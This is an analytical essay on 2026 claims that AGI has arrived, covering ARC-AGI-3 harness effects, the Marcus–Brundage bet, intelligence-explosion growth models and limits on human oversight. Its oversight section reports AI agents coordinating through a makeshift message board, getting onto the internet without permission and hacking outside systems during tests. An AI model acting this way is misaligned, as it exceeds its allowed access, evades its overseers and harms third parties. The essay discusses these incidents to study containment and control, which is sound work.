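OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains why this matters so much. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the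 score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

Astra's scores fit this explanation. In the standard harness, they varied by 45 points depending on the amount of reasoning. When Astra kept its earlier thoughts, they varied by only about three points, and it scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none".

Which score to use depends on whether the claim is about a model or a whole system. People keep their memories between moves, so the adapter allows a fairer comparison with human players. It is also closer to what customers get, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness too.

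Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, especially since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported only 0.43% for the better of those two earlier models.

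A harness can contribute much more than memory. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built, although the model had previously scored 30.2%, less than half of Astra's standard score. A near-perfect result therefore doesn't require a model as strong as Astra, and the people who designed the harness may deserve some of the credit.

Even Astra's 62.7% may be better than a typical person would do. The human score of 100% that reports often give means only that people can solve all the games. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. The comparison is rough because Astra's scores come from a different set of games, and OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure. In the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

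ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thinks the benchmark measures one specific part of intelligence, and he is confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

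OpenAI also revised several published figures after the launch. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that Astra's stated hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A draft for journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the result at maximum reasoning effort. The live post gave 99.99%, which is close to the best result at any setting. Two Stanford researchers call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs tests under different conditions until the number improves. Choosing the best reasoning setting added about one point to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, while choosing the harness added 37 points.

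### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered Huang by pointing to a test he had agreed to long before Astra existed. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

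| Comparable human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; understand a new novel in the same way; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
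| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide the result. The judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, provided it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A system may have some tailoring for particular tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not pass.

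The pass mark puts this test well above ordinary human ability. A system that did all the tasks in the first two groups would have six points and would still need two achievements that few people ever manage. It could reach eight without writing a great novel or screenplay. The judges might accept the Navier–Stokes proof as a Nobel-caliber discovery, and Astra's work on checking it suggests that converting published proofs may be achievable. The standard for that task is strict, requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. "Pulitzer-caliber" is much harder to define, but the bet provides someone to rule on it.

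### Reached years ago, or still incomplete

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before the announcements. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser notes that language is a separate faculty in people, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. This is a good argument that the models were general, but it doesn't show that they had reached human level, which they plainly hadn't in many subjects.

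In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI had arrived, citing success in the Turing test as part of their evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that benchmarks test narrow skills in isolation and that companies increasingly train models to do well on them. They also argue that a machine can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident.

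That experiment is useful because it suggests where a model will go wrong, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case. They present Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as part of the original standard that others have since weakened. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, so by that standard a different way of thinking matters only if it eventually leads to worse results.

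Others think AI still lacks a necessary ability, which for Bostrom is continual learning. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail, and that scratchpads had worked surprisingly well. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, because Astra mastered unfamiliar games once it could keep its reasoning. But human testers spent only about ten minutes on each game, while a good recruit keeps improving for months. A better test would compare a system's work in its first week in a job with its work in the tenth.

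Goertzel and Bach have different complaints. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Matching him on the tasks he tried would not put Astra below human level, so his objection depends on its lack of creativity. Bach wants a system that is more compact than a person and learns much better. People don't meet that standard either, but he is right that today's systems are wasteful. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while the cheapest of Astra's 12 runs through the benchmark cost more than $17,000.

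Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, reject the question of whether humans or AI are more intelligent. They say there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Machines that talk like us create the illusion that they are catching up with us. Their argument is a serious objection to OpenAI's other definition of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which assumes a common scale. It has less force against a claim that comes with a list of tasks, because an employer can test whether a system beats accountants at accounting and translators at translation without a common scale.

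### Announcing the singularity

A few weeks before Astra's release, Elon Musk made a bigger claim, writing on X that the singularity had arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said much the same. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken only of standing in the singularity's "foothills". Marcus complained that none of them had defined the word. It can mean that progress has become impossible to predict, that people can no longer control AI, or that AI is improving itself faster than people can follow, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

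According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organizations and solved open problems in mathematics. Solving those problems is evidence of great ability, but not of runaway progress. The break-ins are relevant to whether people can control AI. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames them on badly isolated test environments and says that other institutions have isolated risky software for years. Marcus adds that people could still switch the systems off.

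Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself. Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main source of improvements to AI, but he regards this as another case of using tools to make better tools. Neither reply settles whether AI has begun to improve itself. To find out, someone would have to measure how much AI speeds up AI research and whether that speed-up is growing.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to treating the feeling of being at a turning point as evidence of one. From anywhere on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks steep and the path behind looks flat, so people at every stage would feel they had reached the decisive moment. Seth thinks we could recognize a singularity only in hindsight. If so, Musk and Altman might turn out to be right, but they had no good way of knowing it in the summer of 2026.

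### Who moved the goalposts?

Supporters of AGI claims often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites chess, which lost much of its importance as a sign of thinking after Deep Blue's victory, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, which received little news coverage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes the same accusation against Marcus, who helped write the definition of AGI based on ten mental abilities but then turned to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

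Abandoning a test can be reasonable. Deep Blue won at chess without any general ability, so chess was a worse test than it had seemed. To distinguish honest revisions from convenient ones, Aguilera Briones (2026) suggests in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever changes a standard should record the change and apply the new standard only to future results.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI. After Astra's success, it also admitted that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines. Marcus didn't invent his test in response to Astra either, and the bet is older than the definition he supposedly abandoned for it. Forrester is right that the bet sets a higher standard than that definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. A critic who uses both can therefore still cite the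 bet after machines meet the definition.

The company leaders have been less consistent. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in the spring of 2026 Brockman put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80% and described a system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. By September he was giving a personal judgment without stating a standard. Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

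Huang's standard was lower still. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a March interview in which the host defined AGI as AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said this was already possible, because nobody had said the company had to last. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on August 26 he told investors the milestone was senseless and AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Limiting the claim to certain tasks leaves the word "general" with little meaning. Eleven days later, he announced AGI's arrival without that qualification. He had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He offered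 no evidence that would outweigh that interest, though the interest doesn't make the claim false.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far, though, in treating work-based definitions as a recent dilution of the term. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military jobs. OpenAI's charter also sets a demanding standard, though Brockman didn't use it.

### What would make Brockman's claim decidable

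Aguilera Briones proposes five criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle a public dispute, and rates the definition low, partial or high on each. A sixth, unrated item records who controls the definition and who gains from it. Applying these items to what Brockman said in September gives the following result.

| Criterion | What it requires | Brockman's statement |
|---|---|---|
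| Operationalizability | A test on whose outcome competent judges would agree | No test |
| Generality | A range of fields fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions | No range of fields |
| Autonomy | A clear position on whether the system must set its own goals | No position |
| Reference standard | Which people the system must match, and at what | Neither |
| Procedural stability | The same rule over time, with a record of any changes | No rule to compare with his spring description |
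| Governance | Disclosure of who wrote the standard, who benefits, who certifies the result and who may change it | OpenAI sells the model, and each reader certifies the result |

Using the charter's definition instead would help only partly. Aguilera Briones rates it as partial on all five criteria because it leaves many details of the comparison open. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, designed the criteria and did the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other people would reach the same results.

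Brockman could easily have supplied the missing details by claiming, for example, that Astra, with its ChatGPT memory settings and no human help after the first instruction, outperforms the median professional of 2025 on at least 90% of a published list of computer-based tasks in each of 50 occupations. He could also have named a panel with no stake in OpenAI to choose the tasks and mark the results. Goertzel might still say that the list left out creativity, and Bostrom that it left out learning on the job. Those would be arguments for a different definition, and the panel could report its result without resolving them.

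## Why passing human level could bring abrupt change

People who expect abrupt change after AI reaches human level give three reasons. A machine that could do researchers' work might speed up AI research itself, its owner could run millions of copies of it, and people might no longer be able to check what it did. Any of these could happen without the others, and none has to begin exactly when a machine reaches human level on a test of general ability. The year after an independent panel certified that a machine had reached human level could therefore look much like the year before.

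### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 can be set out in five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
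5. Machine intelligence would therefore "explode" and leave human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left step 4 implicit, though the conclusion depends on it. A machine that is better than its makers at designing machines can presumably improve on its own design, since its makers were able to produce that design. But the premises don't determine how large the improvement will be. If the first successor is 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the gains continue forever but total only about 21%.

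Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it may not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may be held up by something that AI can't speed up.

Good assumed a more general machine than his argument needed. A machine that was better than people only at AI research could start an intelligence explosion, even if it was bad at law or plumbing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best. If so, the explosion could begin well before AI met a definition of human level such as HLMI, which covers every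 task.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

To work out whether successive improvements would grow or fade, researchers often use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = k × A^φ × R^λ

where A is AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the next step. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries are running out.

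With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows whenever φ is below 1. In industries from farming to computer chips, φ has been well below 1, so companies have had to keep hiring researchers to sustain growth. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

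Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures how efficiently it runs. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(λ + φ)

where c is another constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ + φ − 1), which rises as A grows if λ + φ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

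| λ + φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At 0.8, AI keeps improving forever but more and more slowly, while at 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into 7.7 years. No real process can do that, so the equation must stop describing reality before then, though it could stay accurate for long enough to matter.

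Ord points out that growth of this kind is an explosion in the amount of AI labor, in which the number of AI researchers rises but none of them has to become cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case where this matters because some research tasks still require people. Cheaper AI then helps less and less, because the human tasks hold up the rest of the work. An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over the remaining human tasks, and the slower of these two processes sets the pace. But Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If AI researchers do become cleverer, counting them would understate the growth in research effort.

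### Estimates for AI research

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take their exponents from an earlier study of three areas of AI research. Across those areas, λ averaged 1.40 and φ averaged −0.01. The sum is 1.39, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks. The formula gives an infinite A less than two months after the ninth doubling.

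The exponents behind this calculation are very uncertain. The study's main result was the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. Its central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for the three areas were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, so the data for those areas are compatible with progress that slows down. Computing power was also growing rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

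A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas Ord, following Jones, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. If λ is really 1 but the ratio is right, each doubling would still take only 82% as long as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a similar ratio at about 1, counting both computing power and people as research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. If the ratio were exactly 1, AI progress would neither speed up nor slow down after full automation.

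They also estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work, using Epoch AI's index to measure capability. For progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point raises it by 9%. Over the 12 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, 9% a point compounds to 2.8 times the productivity, compared with more than five times at 15%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

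The 9% is based on engineers' varying reports of how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of about four for the Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but writing code faster may not shorten the time researchers wait for experiments to finish.

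AI companies are quickly handing more of their research over to AI. According to Anthropic, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

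In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such a striking prediction needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical limits to slow progress. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement, for example in chess ratings. The chess example is weak because chess ratings are logarithmic. A program that gains 43 points a year, as chess programs did while crossing the human range, multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.28 each year. Ord notes that the same progress is linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, since the best available estimates include both acceleration and decline.

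### Limits from computing power and time

AI systems doing research would need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other work that never directly became a product. If AI systems produced ideas faster than the available chips could test them, adding more systems would achieve little.

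Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well additional researchers can substitute for computing power. In their baseline model they substituted well, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. A shortage could stop one if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs keep growing. Researchers can predict some large-scale results from small experiments, but nobody knows how far this will work for new ideas.

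AI may speed up only part of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the other part.

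Each round of improvement takes time, too. Ord illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, in which AI researchers design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Speed reaches infinity in this model only because the time needed for a round shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can be extremely fast but can't reach infinity in finite time.

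Frontier training runs can now take three months or more. Fewer than six would fit back to back into Chan and colleagues' 17 months, so each new model would have to be about three times as efficient as the last. This is less demanding than it sounds, because developers can also improve a model between full training runs.

Ord thinks a realistic intelligence explosion might have several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI took over the research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and finally level off. All this could still take only a few years. But the explosion might end far below the theoretical limits of intelligence, and might be confined to tasks with quick, reliable feedback, such as making programs run faster.

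### Running millions of copies

Human-level AI could bring abrupt change even if it never improved itself. Educating a human expert takes decades, but once a company has one AI system that can do an expert's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, each with everything the original has learned at work.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers that might be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all its chips this way.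 Even so, a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, while the leading AI companies now employ thousands.

The number of possible copies is also growing. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into a measure called *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need only a third as much of it for the same result. Together these trends multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. If this continued for ten years, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold, enough to run 10 billion AI systems for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

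Spending can't grow at that rate indefinitely. Even if it stopped growing, better chips and software would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. This calculation extends trends that began when people did nearly all the research, so it doesn't assume that AI will do any of it.

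The ability to copy AI is probably the best reason to think that human level in particular matters. If a company has 1,000 experts, and its AI is reliable enough for each of them to supervise ten copies, it can use at most 10,000 copies, however many chips it owns. If a slightly better version needs no supervision, the company is limited only by its chips and may be able to run millions. This change would be spread out over time if AI's abilities are uneven, since it would stop needing supervision on some tasks years before others.

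Running a million copies of an AI system doesn't make it a million times as useful, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and copies of one model may all miss the same things. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of identical models can gain as much from working together as groups of people with different skills. More advanced AI may also need much more computing power per copy.

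Copies could be faster as well as more numerous. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence. He imagines minds living inside ever faster computers, who might notice only that the physical world seemed to slow down. They would wait a very long time, by their own clocks, for a chemical reaction or a new chip factory, and such delays could matter more in most of the economy than in AI research.

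Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers could continue to scale up computing power, data and models, discover a new type of AI, organize many AGI systems into a more capable group, or let AI improve itself. They could follow several routes at once, and progress on one would help with the others. Millions of copies of a human-level system might even reach ASI without any single copy improving, if they could work together as well as a good research institute. Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow progress, and they treat the size of each as an open question.

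| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality human data runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Current methods | Today's kind of neural network can't reach AGI | New methods, which weaker AI may help to find |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries are gone | Many cheap AI researchers |
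| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct contact with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score general ability above human level | AI that helps to create tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Commercial and international competition |

The abstraction problem is the most speculative of these. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could have developed general relativity, since it would have lacked concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't settle whether AI can form new concepts, because a proof can be new without introducing one. Even if every AI system were limited to human concepts, large groups of them could still outperform human organizations.

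### Checking work that people could not do themselves

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People would then depend on the machine for advice about controlling it, and they could trust that advice only if the machine was already on their side.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), compares humans facing more intelligent machines with gorillas. The gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide, though few people wish them harm. The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can take control of another's future without hostility. It is less useful as a prediction, because people design AI systems, can test them before release and can control their power supply, whereas gorillas had no such influence over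 humans.

Those advantages help only if people notice when something is wrong. A manager can check a programmer's work by redoing it, reading it closely or running the program. If the programmer is an AI system more skilled than the manager, the manager's own version is no longer more reliable, and close reading may miss mistakes the manager would never have thought of or that the AI has hidden. Running the program still works when failures are quick and obvious. A computer can check a formal proof however clever its author is, but there is no comparable way to check that a new training method has produced an honest model.

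Even at human level, AI researchers could produce more work than people can easily supervise. If a company with 2,000 researchers ran 2 million AI ones, each person would have to supervise 1,000. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research will gradually lose the skills to judge it, and that a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with its developers') could pass its faults on to its successors. Anthropic, which is automating its own research, warns in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

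Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations.

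These break-ins show that developers have trouble containing even AI that they can still catch. They aren't examples of humanity losing control of a superhuman system, because people found out and could respond. Whether containment gets harder as AI improves depends partly on whether AI can help with oversight. Some researchers propose breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for people or weaker AI systems to judge. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

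Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement might also stall if nobody could tell which changes were improvements, and this could slow an explosion. The protection would be only partial, because speed and coding skill are much easier to score than honesty. A system could keep getting faster and better at coding while nobody knew how its honesty was changing.

Rapid progress would also make it harder for companies and governments to restrain each other. At today's rate of software progress, a developer three months ahead of its rival has software about 1.6 times as efficient. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would make its software about 100 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. Rivals would have less to fear if they could quickly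 copy the leader's methods.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to assess a version of Good's argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

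Respondents were more cautious when asked what would happen within two years of HLMI.

| Median chance | Within two years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Most respondents therefore expected great changes within a working lifetime but not within two years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously. Researchers in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years sooner than they had in 2016, but their answers about what would follow were almost the same. Only the last median changed, rising from 50% to 60%.

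Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The lowest figure comes from a question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and the higher ones from questions directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These answers are weak evidence about how abrupt the change would be, since a catastrophe could follow slow or fast change. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

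A smaller study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was before 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%.

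The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The study asked about several extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. The gap remained even on the assumption that AI progress became ten times faster, because the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such upheavals.

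## Why outperforming humans on many tasks might change society slowly

Many economists and some computer scientists share the superforecasters' doubts. They think machines could outperform people at most tasks and still change society only as fast as organizations, laws and habits change, which has usually taken decades. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects will come gradually. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

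### From a better model to a changed economy

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes the argument as a series of steps. Researchers invent a new method, companies build products with it, and people and firms decide to use them. Organizations and governments then change their procedures, laws and norms to suit the technology. In a presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models were the invention, AI code editors were the product, and early adopters used the editors to make simple apps.

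Each step between developing a model and using it widely takes its own time. Suppose a new model reads X-rays better than any radiologist. A company still has to make it work with hospital records, a regulator has to approve it, and hospitals have to buy it and decide who signs the report and who is liable for a mistake. Developing the next model in six months instead of two years would not shorten any of those later steps.

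In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and because it had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy. Even in the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable for how long growth continued, annual growth averaged less than 3%.

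Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who warn about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to. A model might design better drug trials than any medical researcher, but it can't do the researcher's job unless society lets it run experiments on patients. For this reason, they think the definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than the machine itself, so no laboratory test could show that a system meets it.

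The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that people will keep power away from capable machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to avoid deploying AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to strengthen their incentive to do so. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, which shows that a system can also end up with more power than its developers meant to give it.

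Slow diffusion doesn't protect against deliberate misuse. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Employment in a country could therefore change little in the same year that AI made cyberattacks much worse. Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism about misuse on a separate argument, that society can build up its defenses.

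### What happens when AI speeds up part of a job

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each case, nine on research and drafting and one on advising the client. If AI does the research and drafting instantly, she can handle ten cases in the time one used to take, but no more, because each client still needs an hour of advice. Advising clients has become the bottleneck task, the one that limits the output of the whole process.

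In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Output if that share is 10 times as fast | Output if that share is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

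The formula implies that the largest gains come last. Automating the first 90% of the work multiplies output by up to ten, and automating the next 9% multiplies it by ten again. Steady progress in automation could therefore look disappointing for years before it had dramatic effects.

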